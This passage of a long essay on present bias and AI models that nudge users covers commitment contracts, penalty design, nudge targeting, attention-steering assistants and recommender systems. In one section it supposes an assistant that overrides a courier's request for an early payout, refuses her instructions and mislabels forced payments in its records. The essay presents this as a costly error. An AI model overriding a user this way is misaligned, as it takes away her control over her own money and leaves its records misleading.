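John looked for more direct evidence of partial naivety by combining a measure of present bias in choices over money with a measure of how tempted people expected to be. For the second, the survey asked how they would ideally spread ten restaurant vouchers over two years and how they would be tempted to spread them. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were more likely to open the account and default. Those who reported strong temptation tended not to open it, and those who did chose larger penalties.

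This evidence is suggestive at best, because it relies on choices about money that a shortage of cash can distort. Only about 22 percent of the defaulters, roughly 14 people, counted as present-biased, compared with 17 percent of the whole sample. Clients also defaulted more often if they had little say over household spending or if their household had lost an earner to illness or death. John checked whether excessive optimism about income could explain the present-biased answers, but the people who gave them were no more optimistic than others. But some clients probably defaulted because a spouse objected to the deposits, and a larger penalty would only have left them worse off.

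A designer might try to avoid the problem by setting high fines. In the exercise example with one bad week in ten, doubling the fine from 1.5 to 3 costs a user who otherwise keeps to her plan only another 0.15 a week on average. If the fine is slightly too low, she loses the whole benefit of the commitment. Setting it too high is therefore a much smaller mistake, as long as it stays low enough for her to pay in a bad week. However, John warns that offering only large penalties would deter people who need them but don't realise it, as well as people for whom a small one would be enough.

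A gentler account in the same experiment had the opposite weakness. It blocked withdrawals until the client reached a chosen date or sum, but didn't require any deposits. It was more popular, and 42 percent opened one, but it raised average savings by only 148 pesos. Of its clients, 79 percent made no deposit after the first. Clients who had chosen a date got their money back on that date however little they had saved, but those who had chosen a sum could have their first deposit frozen indefinitely.

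### Learning from repeated choices

The gym members chose their contracts once, and at first the savers did too. People who face the same choice many times might learn whether commitment suits them. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) provides the best evidence for this, from a year-long experiment that predates the gym study. The participants were 102 employees of an Indian data-entry firm, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty policies (*The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*).

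The workers could choose contracts that penalised low output and paid nothing extra for high output. In a 2013 draft, Kaur and colleagues report that workers chose these contracts 36 percent of the time, and that using them raised output as much as an 18 percent increase in pay per unit would have.

The researchers also measured self-control without relying on surveys. They assigned paydays at random and found that people worked harder as payday approached, as present-biased workers would when the reward is nearly immediate. The workers whose effort rose most before payday also tended to respond most to the penalty contracts, and Kaur and colleagues found that this link strengthened with experience. Similarly, Carrera and colleagues report that choosing the contracts was associated with signs of time inconsistency only after workers had used them repeatedly, which suggests that many early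 choices were errors.

Schilbach's experiment on drinking in India, which offered payments that depended on passing a breath test, also had people choose more than once. Carrera and colleagues cite it alongside the data-entry study as a reason to study repeated decisions. Demand for the sobriety condition was fairly robust to price. About 49 percent of participants chose it when it was free, and 32 percent still did when it meant giving up money. The table lists these results with others that John collected. Researchers defined success differently in each study, so the percentages are only loosely comparable.

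| Commitment | Chose it | Followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry targets, India | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |
| Sobriety payments, India | 49% free, 32% costly | 63% | 30–60 rupees a day |
| Pledge to keep going to a workplace gym | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Fixed savings deposits, Philippines | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Savings forfeited for smoking, Philippines | 11% | 34% | The savings |
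| Commercial bets on losing weight | Not known | 20% | $143 on average |

John notes that the researchers set a large penalty for the data-entry workers, but the workers chose their own targets and kept them cautious. An assistant could similarly suggest a modest goal with a serious consequence, though with less confidence than the firm, since a data-entry worker's day is probably more predictable than most people's evenings.

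The savers seem to have learned too. When the bank invited clients to reserve the fixed-deposit account for a second round, 71 percent of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35 percent of those who had succeeded. Some of those who had succeeded may simply have had nothing more to save for. When a commitment is offered again, the people who take it up are probably better suited to it, but many of the defaulters lost their opening deposit in the first round. An assistant could avoid such losses by offering a trial week in which it reports what the user would have forfeited and charges nothing. Without a real penalty, though, the trial would show how the user behaves unaided, but not whether the penalty would work.

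### Setting penalties when β is unknown

Carefully placed penalties can sometimes work for a range of users, so a designer doesn't need to know each user's β. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) studies this in a mathematical model of projects. A project is a set of routes from a start to a goal, and every step on a route takes some effort. The person is naive, and δ = 1. At each point, she adds the effort of the next step to β times the least effort needed to reach the goal from there. She quits if the total is more than β times the reward at the goal.

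In the main example, Alice and Bob have two weeks to train for a race. Each week they choose workout A or workout B. How much effort the race takes depends on how they trained, and mixing the two workouts is the worst preparation.

| Training | Week 1 | Week 2 | Race | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| B, then B | 3 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| B, then A | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
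| A, then B | 1 | 9 | 16 | 26 |

Suppose the reward for finishing is 27, Alice's β is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.51. In the first week, two rounds of A look to Alice like an effort of 1 + 0.49 × 14 = 7.86 and two rounds of B like 3 + 0.49 × 10 = 7.90, so she starts with A, sticks with it and runs the race. For Bob the same two sums are 8.14 and 8.10, so he starts with B. In the second week, continuing with B looks to him like 9 + 0.51 × 1 = 9.51 and switching to A like 1 + 0.51 × 16 = 9.16, so he switches. On race day, the race takes an effort of 16, but the reward feels like only 0.51 × 27 = 13.77, so he gives up. Bob is slightly less present-biased than Alice, but he trains for two weeks and gets no reward.

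A penalty of 0.5 on switching from B to A solves the problem. The penalty makes switching look like 9.66 to Bob, so he continues with B and finishes the race with the least total effort. Alice never wanted to switch, so the penalty doesn't affect her. Neither of them incurs it, and the designer didn't have to tell them apart.

Albers and Kraft prove a similar result for every project of this kind. When the designer knows only that β lies in some range, the right penalties can keep everyone going with a reward at most twice what the hardest person in that range to motivate would need if their β were known. This bound holds however wide the range is. The comparison is with the hardest person to motivate because someone with a β of 0.1 needs a far larger reward than an unbiased person, whatever the penalties are.

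The guarantee is weaker if a person's β changes over time. The reward may then have to be larger by a factor of up to

1 + (highest β) / (lowest β)

For a user whose β is 0.9 when she is rested and 0.45 when she is tired, this gives a factor of 3. If her β could fall to 0.09, the factor would be 11. Some growth with the ratio of the highest β to the lowest is unavoidable, because there are projects in which the factor approaches half that ratio. An assistant with an uncertain but stable estimate of β is therefore better off than one whose user varies from day to day.

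Finding good penalties also takes computation. For a fixed but unknown β, Albers and Kraft give an efficient method for finding penalties that require at most twice the smallest possible reward. They also show that no efficient method can always come within about 8 percent of the smallest reward, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

These bounds concern only the size of the reward. They leave out users' effort, the penalties and the value of being free to stop, so a bound of 2 doesn't mean that a penalty scheme at most doubles the burden on a user. In the model, success means reaching the goal, and the effort of every step is fixed in advance. If Bob tore a muscle in the second week, he might do best to abandon the race, but a scheme that kept him going would still count as a success. Leaving out such changes can matter a lot, as in the weekly exercise class, where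 all the harm from forcing an unbiased user to attend comes from the bad weeks. A designer could use the method to place penalties efficiently, but would need a separate way to release people whose circumstances change.

### How strict software should be

Many people already use software to hold themselves to commitments, mostly about their use of other software. *SwitchTube*, presented at a conference in 2023 and reposted online in 2026, cites a review of 367 tools for digital self-control. About half of the Chrome browser tools hid distracting features, such as Facebook's newsfeed, and about 60 percent of the tools in Google's app store blocked apps.

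The tools differ widely in strictness. Apple's Screen Time lets users dismiss their limits with a tap, while a program called Freedom blocks websites with no way to override it. Earlier studies generally found that stricter tools cut screen time more but also frustrate people, who may then abandon them. Users of HabitLab, a tool with several levels of difficulty, tended to start with the hard levels and drift to easier ones, while still hoping to go back. Usage records alone can't show whether they gave in to temptation or learned how much flexibility they needed.

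Some tools fall between the extremes and require effort. One makes the user type an arbitrary string of digits before it opens a distracting app. This works like the fine in the exercise example, except that the effort comes immediately, so present bias doesn't lead her to discount it. The gym contracts lacked that advantage because the $80 came only after the four weeks had ended. With the typing tool, she can still open the app when she has a good reason.

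Blocking also assumes that the user wants less of something. *SwitchTube* surveyed 606 American YouTube users, and about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. Only about a third of their goals involved watching less, while about half involved watching different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedies. A daily time limit would block programming tutorials as well as comedy clips.

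The app they built has a Focus Mode, which opens on a search box, and an Explore Mode, which opens on recommendations. In a field test, 46 people used three versions for a week each: one with only Focus Mode, one with only Explore Mode, and one that let them switch freely. People felt more in control and more satisfied with the switchable version, and it fitted their goals better, even though a tempted user could simply change modes. Some liked to begin with a search and explore from there.

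The participants had said they wanted to change their habits, so they were probably more ready than most people to use Focus Mode as intended. A week with each version is also short, given how HabitLab's users drifted over time. For someone like those users, the assistant could keep the switch but add a short typing task only for going from Focus to Explore. The task would take a few seconds for someone with a good reason to switch, and it might lead someone with a β of 0.55 to leave the recommendations for later.

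## Nudges, friction and overrides based on a wrong estimate

A commitment usually needs the user's agreement, but an assistant can send a reminder, change a default or add a delay without asking her. How strong these interventions should be depends on her β.

### How strong a nudge should be

The standard correction in economics is to push a person by the size of her internality, which for exercise is (1 − β) × the later benefit. She then chooses as she would if her β were 1. With a benefit of 10 and a β of 0.6, the right push is 4.

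Suppose the effort of exercising varies from day to day and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 units. On the long-run view, the user should go whenever the effort is below 10. Without a push, a user with β = 0.6 goes only when it is below 6. She skips the fifth of days when it is between 6 and 10, and loses an average of 2 units on each. Her bias therefore causes an average loss of 0.40 units a day, which the push of 4 eliminates.

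The same push makes an unbiased user go whenever the cost is below 14. On the fifth of days when it is between 10 and 14, she loses an average of 2 units by going, so the push costs her 0.40 a day, exactly what no push costs the other user. In general,

average daily loss = (push − (1 − β) × 10)² / 40

| Push | Loss if unbiased | Loss if β = 0.6 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
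| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

Harm grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the harm to a quarter. An assistant that can't tell the two users apart should therefore push by 2. If only one user in four has a β of 0.6, the best push falls to 1. Pushing everyone by 4 would then do an average of 0.30 in harm a day, three times as much as leaving everyone alone.

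This calculation assumes that both users have the same amount at stake. If the present-biased user gained 20 from exercise instead of 10, she would lose 1.60 a day without help, and the best push for an even mix of the two users would rise to 4.

It also assumes that the nudge changes choices as a price would, without being unpleasant in itself, but friction and guilt are unpleasant. Suppose the assistant creates its push of 4 by making the user complete a tedious form whenever she skips exercise, and the form causes her 4 units of discomfort. The user with β = 0.6 still skips half of all days, so the forms cause her an average of 2 units of discomfort a day, five times what she gains from better choices. Even if the form produced the same push with only a fifth of the discomfort, it would cancel her gain.

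Finally, the calculation treats the assistant's push as equally strong for everyone. Suppose that half of the users with β = 0.6 ignore a reminder and the other half respond as if it were a push of 8. The average push is 4, which is the right size, but every user is still off by 4 and loses 0.40 a day. The reminder raises average attendance to the ideal level, but no user is better off for it.

### Who responds

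Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, make this point for markets in general. When a nudge leaves prices unchanged, the loss in their model depends on the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, as in the formula above. In their example of a warning label on sugary drinks, inattentive buyers, who drink too much, ignore the label, while "health nuts", who were already choosing well, overreact to it. Average consumption falls, but buyers are worse off.

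The researchers tested real labels in two online experiments. In one, Americans said how much they would pay to lease various cars, before and after seeing fuel-economy labels. The researchers compared each person's answers with what the cars were worth to them, given their mileage and local petrol price. In the other, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received a drink they had chosen.

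Both kinds of label moved the average choice in the intended direction. The fuel labels reduced what people would pay for the less efficient car by an average of $59 a year. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and had no clear relation to how mistaken people had been. The labels would have produced a gain of $4.36 per car per year if everyone had responded alike, but the estimate that included the variation was a loss of seven cents.

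The drink labels had smaller effects on people with a larger estimated bias. Graphic health warnings, for instance, had almost three times less effect on people who said they "definitely" drank more sugary drinks than they should. On average, people said they would pay about $1 to avoid those warnings on a 12-pack. Still, without a tax, the drink labels as a group slightly raised estimated welfare, because people were drinking far more than was good for them.

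These estimates include harm to others, such as pollution, so they don't measure the buyers' welfare alone. The car choices were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred bias in drink choices from survey answers about nutrition and self-control. Allcott and colleagues don't expect the exact figures to hold elsewhere, but their general lesson applies to an assistant. A rise in average saving or exercise doesn't show that the users who changed were the ones who needed to.

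Spending reminders raise the same problem. *Tightwads and Spendthrifts*, by Cryder, Loewenstein and Rick, argues that some people ("tightwads") find paying so painful that they spend less than they would ideally like, while others ("spendthrifts") feel too little pain and spend more. In a laboratory study, *Nudges that hurt those already hurting*, Thunström, Gilbert and Jones Ritten (2018) reminded people that money spent now is not available for other things. The reminder cut spending among tightwads and had no effect on spendthrifts. The researchers then tried a nudge meant to encourage spending, but participants took it as another reminder about money, and again only the tightwads cut back.

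*Research suggests budget reminders cause unexpected consumer behavior* (2017) describes work that grew out of research on what people would pay for honey from Wyoming, so the findings may not predict how people respond to a reminder about a month's budget. In an earlier paper, *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick and co-authors found the opposite. Fewer people wanted to buy a DVD when told that not buying it meant "keeping the money for other purchases". ScienceBlog reports that reminders of this kind affected tightwads less than spendthrifts. One possible reason is that tightwads already think about what else the money could buy. Because the results conflict, an assistant can't assume that a budget alert will influence the users who overspend and would have to check who responds.

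A nudge can also make people feel worse without changing what they do. Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, asked 417 Americans to imagine choosing between two pasta dishes, and assigned 1,000 calories to the dish each person preferred and 500 to the other. People with low self-control over eating tended to feel worse about seeing the calorie information than people with more self-control, and to reduce their demand for the higher-calorie dish by less. On average, participants valued the information at 39 cents, but 45 percent would have paid to avoid it. Because the meals were imaginary, participants may have overstated how much they would pay.

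Better targeting can make nudges considerably more beneficial. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours. The reports raised welfare overall, but by less than standard evaluations suggested, because those evaluations ignored the costs to recipients. The researchers estimated that using an algorithm to choose who receives the reports would double the gain. An assistant has more information about its users than an energy company has about its customers, so it might do as well or better if it selects people who benefit and not just people who respond.

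### Assistants that steer attention

Some assistants avoid estimating β by asking the user what she intends to do and reminding her when she does something else. One example is INA, described in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The user types an intention, such as "study", and answers a couple of questions to make it more precise. Every two seconds, a language model compares the intention with a screenshot. If she appears distracted for more than four seconds, INA politely suggests that she return to her task, and repeats the suggestion every 30 seconds until she does.

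INA judges distraction by what the user recently said she wanted to do, so it can protect rest as much as work. If she says she wants to relax with YouTube, it treats her work messages as the distraction. It can still flag a change of plan as a lapse, but she can correct it by marking the alert as wrong or entering a new intention.

Choi and colleagues tested INA on 22 students and job-seekers. In random order, each participant spent a week with INA, a week with a simple program that repeated their stated intention every 25 minutes, and a week with a program that only recorded activity. The table shows the main results, with the last three rows on five-point scales.

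| Measure | INA | Simple reminder | Recording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off task | 10.4% | 16.6% | – |
| How well activity matched intention, by own rating | 4.44 | 4.23 | – |
| Concentration over the week, by own rating | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| Freedom from disruption, by own rating | 3.09 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

The first result is weaker than it looks because the language model that estimated time off task used the same scoring method that triggered INA's alerts. Participants may partly have learned to avoid whatever set off the alerts. Their own ratings were also better with INA, but only slightly, and those ratings correlated weakly with the model's estimates (−0.20). The study included only people who reported at least moderate distraction, so it provides little evidence about the drawbacks INA would have for someone who concentrates well unaided.

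For someone who is rarely off task, a larger share of INA's flags would be false alarms. On a test set in which about 44 percent of moments were off task, 96 percent of the moments INA flagged were real distractions. If the same error rates held for someone who was off task 10 percent of the time, about 77 percent of the flagged moments would be real distractions. In the field, participants rated 161 of INA's notifications and marked 50 of them, or 31 percent, as incorrect. That figure isn't an error rate, because people may be more likely to rate a notification that surprises them.

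### Assistants that help set goals

An assistant can also intervene earlier, while the user is deciding what to aim for. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots. The most basic explained what makes a good goal and plan, then recorded whatever the person typed. The most elaborate led people through the process step by step, suggested examples, and asked them to fill in anything missing, such as a date or a way to measure success.

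Independent raters scored the goals and plans produced with the elaborate chatbot much higher. The average score for goal specificity rose from 2.15 to 3.62 out of 4, and the average score for plans, which were supposed to link an action to a particular time or situation, rose from 0.85 to 3.24. But participants' stated intention to act fell significantly, from 5.87 to 5.22. Their average commitment to the goal was also lower, at 3.96 against 4.22 on a five-point scale, although the overall effect on commitment was not significant in the main test.

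Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details made people more aware of the effort involved, or that the goal felt less like their own by the end. They point out that lower commitment could protect people from pursuing goals that don't suit them. Present bias could also explain the lower commitment, but the study did not test this. In the exercise example from the start, a user with β = 0.7 values exercising tomorrow at 1.4 and exercising now at −1. A chatbot that turns "exercise more" into "run this evening" brings the effort closer to the present, and that alone may be enough to lose her agreement.

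If so, a designer who saw her intention fall could easily misread it as a sign that the goal was wrong for her. The experiment ended after a 10-to-15-minute session and a questionnaire, so it can't show whether the people with better plans and weaker intentions later did more or less.

### Reminders that need no diagnosis

In August 2025, OpenAI added messages to ChatGPT that suggest a break after a long conversation. A California law, SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Both kinds of reminder depend on elapsed time rather than an estimate of anyone's self-control, and users can continue after seeing them.

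A weak nudge for everyone can be worthwhile. In the exercise example, a push of 1 makes an unbiased user worse off by 0.025 a day and a user with β = 0.6 better off by 0.175, seven times as much. It does more good than harm if more than one user in eight has that β. This again assumes that the reminder isn't unpleasant in itself and that biased users don't ignore it.

The simple program in Choi and colleagues' study is the closest test of this idea among the assistants described above. Participants reported better concentration with it than with recording alone, though the difference was barely significant, and they found it no more disruptive. But the program also asked them to type an intention before each session, which 77 percent said had helped, and several said they had ignored the reminders. A break reminder in a chatbot usually comes without a stated intention, so it may help less.

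### What an override prevents an assistant from learning

A nudge lets the user act on what she knows about the day. If the assistant in the example above instead made her exercise every day, her average cost and benefit would both be 10, so she would gain nothing. Without any intervention, she would gain an average of 2.50 a day if unbiased and 2.10 if her β were 0.6. An override that ignores the day's cost is therefore worse in both cases than the worst nudge in the table.

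An override also removes the evidence that could correct the assistant's mistake. Suppose the assistant believes with probability 0.75 that the courier is present-biased, because she once cashed out early and its model omitted cash shortages. In fact she was short of cash that week and no longer is. As before, the assistant expects a present-biased courier to cash out on 80 percent of Fridays and an unbiased courier with enough cash to do so on 20 percent. Each time she is free to choose and waits for the $100, the odds that she is present-biased fall to a quarter of what they were.

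A strong reminder makes the assistant slower to correct a wrong estimate. If the reminder made a present-biased courier wait for the later payment on 40 percent of Fridays instead of 20, and didn't change an unbiased courier's choices, seeing the courier wait would halve the odds that she is present-biased instead of cutting them to a quarter. Under an override, she receives the later payment whatever her degree of present bias (β), so the assistant can't learn anything about her from the payment.

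| Fridays that ended in the later payment | Free choice | Strong reminder | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

An assistant that intervenes whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 would leave her alone after one Friday of free choice or two Fridays with a reminder. If it overrode her choice instead, it would never stop, because the override would keep its estimate from changing.

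Careless record-keeping can make matters worse. If the assistant credits itself with saving her $5 every Friday, its records will show the override succeeding even in weeks when she would have waited anyway. If it records the forced payments as her own choices, it will conclude after three weeks that she is almost certainly unbiased, even when she isn't. It will then lift the override, and if she is present-biased, she will go back to cashing out and the assistant will have to start again.

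The assistant might still learn something from the instructions it refuses. If the courier says she wants to wait, that is evidence against present bias, just as a free choice would be. But if she asks for the $95, the assistant can't see whether she would have spent it on an overdue bill or on headphones, because she doesn't receive it that day. After a few refusals, she may stop asking or arrange the payout directly with her employer. If the assistant reads her silence as agreement, it will become more confident in its wrong estimate.

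This can cost as much as a miss. Suppose the unbiased courier needs the early payout on one Friday in five, each time to avoid a $30 late fee. Each refusal on those Fridays leaves her $25 worse off, an average of $5 a week or $260 a year. The present-biased courier lost the same amount when the assistant sped up her payouts. The assistant's records would show only 52 payments of $100.

These figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them, and a designer can reduce it cheaply. The assistant could leave one Friday a month free and record what the courier chooses. A present-biased courier would lose an average of $4 that day, while an unbiased one who waited would immediately lower the assistant's estimate from 0.75 to 0.43. The assistant could also label every forced payment as forced, which would cost nothing. An alert like INA's has less need for either precaution because the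 user can dismiss it, carry on and mark it as wrong.

### Users who ask to be directed

People also hand decisions to an assistant voluntarily. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how often they do, drawn from 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values.

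In the cases closest to the courier's, users delegated personal decisions. Some repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the assistant's words unchanged. Others treated the assistant as an authority, asked permission for basic decisions, and wanted it to command or discipline them. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted actions, meaning that a user handed over many decisions across different parts of life. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

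Signs of actual harm were rarer. About one conversation in 5,500 contained evidence that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the assistant had written. One theme among these users was "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of actual harm a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. A language model rated the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a fairly loose standard of agreement.

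None of these figures measures overrides, because the users asked for direction and remained free to ignore it. The study has no category for an assistant that refuses an instruction, so the low rates can't show that overrides are rare or harmless. A request for direction also doesn't establish that a user is present-biased. She may be a sophisticated person looking for a commitment, or she may have stopped trusting her own judgement. The researchers say that deference isn't necessarily a problem.

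The study does show a problem with judging either kind of intervention by user approval. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Someone who wants to be told what to do may like the answer at the time and regret it later. A present-biased courier whose assistant holds back her $95 might complain on Friday but be grateful by Sunday. An unbiased courier with a bill to pay would complain on both days, so a rating collected on Friday would be the same for both couriers.

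## What neglecting real self-control problems costs

An assistant that treated whatever a user chose as what she wanted would raise no false alarms and never lock up a payout, but it would miss every self-control problem. It could also make some of them worse if it used her past choices to decide what to offer next. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a system can do this even when its designers care only about the user's welfare. They compare such a system to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

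### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Their model treats a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. The reflective one decides whether to open the app at all. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. The impulsive one reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p the item appeals to it, and she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. The reflective one can end the session only when an item lacks that appeal. On average,

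session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants to see. The second covers those she sees after she has had enough, when she gains nothing and loses W on each. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average items per visit | Average welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
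| Holds her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Hardest | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A six-item session can be worth 3.0 or 1.5 to her, and a platform that records only session length can't tell which. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, her sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.71, where a visit is worth nothing to her, and beyond that she quits. The designers would see engagement rise steadily until one of their heaviest users deleted her account.

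She quits because her reflective side foresees how the visit will go. A naive user, who expects to stop when she has had enough, would value every visit at 2.5. At p = 0.75 she would keep coming back and lose 0.5 each time.

Impulsive consumption isn't always harmful. While a user is still interested, an impulse to continue doesn't harm her, because she would have seen the next item anyway. Content can also become more gripping and more valuable together. If its value (v) rises by 0.8 for each unit of how gripping it is (p), her welfare climbs from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.86. An assistant that blocked everything gripping would therefore deprive her of some benefit.

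Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in meant to help users would face the same difficulty as the platform if it reordered a feed based on their activity. So would an AI assistant that chose videos based on a user's viewing history. Their model contains no data, so it can't show how often engagement and welfare diverge.

### Separating value from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose measuring the divergence by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In their model, every item has an enrichment (its real value to the user) and a temptation (its immediate pull). Both choices and ratings depend on a weighted average of the two, but the researchers assume ratings give more weight to enrichment because people reflect more when they rate something.

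The table uses invented items. Enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, which are typical values in the paper's simulations. The last two columns show how much enrichment the user ends up with if her alternative to the video is online gambling (enrichment 0, temptation 7) or studying for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 2).

| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score | Outcome if she might gamble | Outcome if she might study |
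|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 (she gambles) | 9 (she studies) |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat clips | 1 | 10 | 7.75 | 3.25 | 1 | 1 |

A system that learns from choices would recommend the cat clips. One that learns from ratings would recommend the lecture, but the user would gamble instead of watching it. Similarly, one of the researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise do. The popular science video keeps her from gambling, but if she should be studying, the dull lecture is best because she won't watch it.

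A designer who knows the two weights can work out both qualities from the scores. The cat clips' scores of 7.75 and 3.25 fit only an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 10. In practice the system has to estimate the weights too, and a wrong assumption about them distorts the estimates of both qualities. A designer who assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment would put the cat clips' enrichment at 3.25 instead of 1.

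In simulations, the method gave users more enrichment than the alternatives did, including systems based only on clicks or only on ratings. One simulation used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. But that dataset doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so Anwar and colleagues had to simulate those choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The tests show that the method works if the model is right. The model's most doubtful assumption is that ratings are reflective, since Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude's users suggests that a thumbs-up given on the spot may measure temptation as much as value.

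### Limits and incentives on social media

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured self-control problems in people's actual social media use. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

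The researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before the temptation arose. When they reached the limit, some could extend it at once, others only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others not at all. The tool was optional, but 89 percent set a limit tight enough to cut into their usual use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

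Confused or agreeable answers, which seem to have inflated demand for Carrera and colleagues' gym contracts, don't easily explain this. People kept their limits for weeks, and on average they were willing to give up $4.20 for another three weeks of access. The help also improved survey measures of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had shown more interest in cutting down, or more signs of addiction, at the start.

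Separately, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the offer lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This persistence suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

Habit makes a self-control problem more costly because giving in today increases tomorrow's demand. In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results, an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes in the next through habit, 0.10 in the one after, and less and less from then on. Added up over all past periods, each minute of regular use creates demand for about 0.49 more. The limits initially cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, which the researchers treat as the direct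 effect of removing temptation. The long-run effect is then

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) = 48 minutes a day

which is 31 percent of the original 153. By this estimate, self-control problems cause almost a third of participants' social media use.

The estimate depends on a model in which the effect of the limits grows as old habits fade. In the study, the effect shrank slightly. Surveys guided participants through setting their limits, so a tool without that guidance would probably do less. Participants also spent about 12 of the 22 minutes they saved each day on other apps on the same phone. But adjusting the sample to resemble American adults more closely raised the estimate, and so did most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried.

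The average loss is small in money. The researchers estimate that temptation makes an hour on these apps seem $1.09 more valuable than it is. A user loses at that rate on her last excess minute but nearly breaks even on her first, so on average she loses at half that rate. Leaving habit aside, her 24.3 excess minutes a day cost her 0.5 × 1.09 × 24.3/60 = $0.22, or $4.62 over three weeks. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts the total for American users at about $20 billion a year. It adds that people can overuse a product and still gain from it overall.

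A minority of users have much more at stake than the average user. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The calculated loss grows with the square of this excess use, so among users who respond alike to prices, someone with five times the excess loses 25 times as much. An assistant that ignored self-control problems would do most of its harm to the users with the most excess use.

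### Why waiting for a request isn't neutral

An assistant designed, out of caution, to help with self-control only when asked would have missed most of the people in the phone experiment who accepted help when offered it. Before the experiment, only about 5 percent of the people surveyed were using an app to limit their phone use. The researchers excluded them, and 89 percent of the others who received the tool then set binding limits.

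Naivety is probably one reason they hadn't sought it. Participants who had neither the limits nor the bonus underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about six minutes a day, even though they had just seen their recent average in the survey. The model implies that people underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

Gym memberships are an older and more expensive example. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analysed the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Eighty percent of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, the average unsubsidised member could have saved about $600 of the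 roughly $1,400 they paid.

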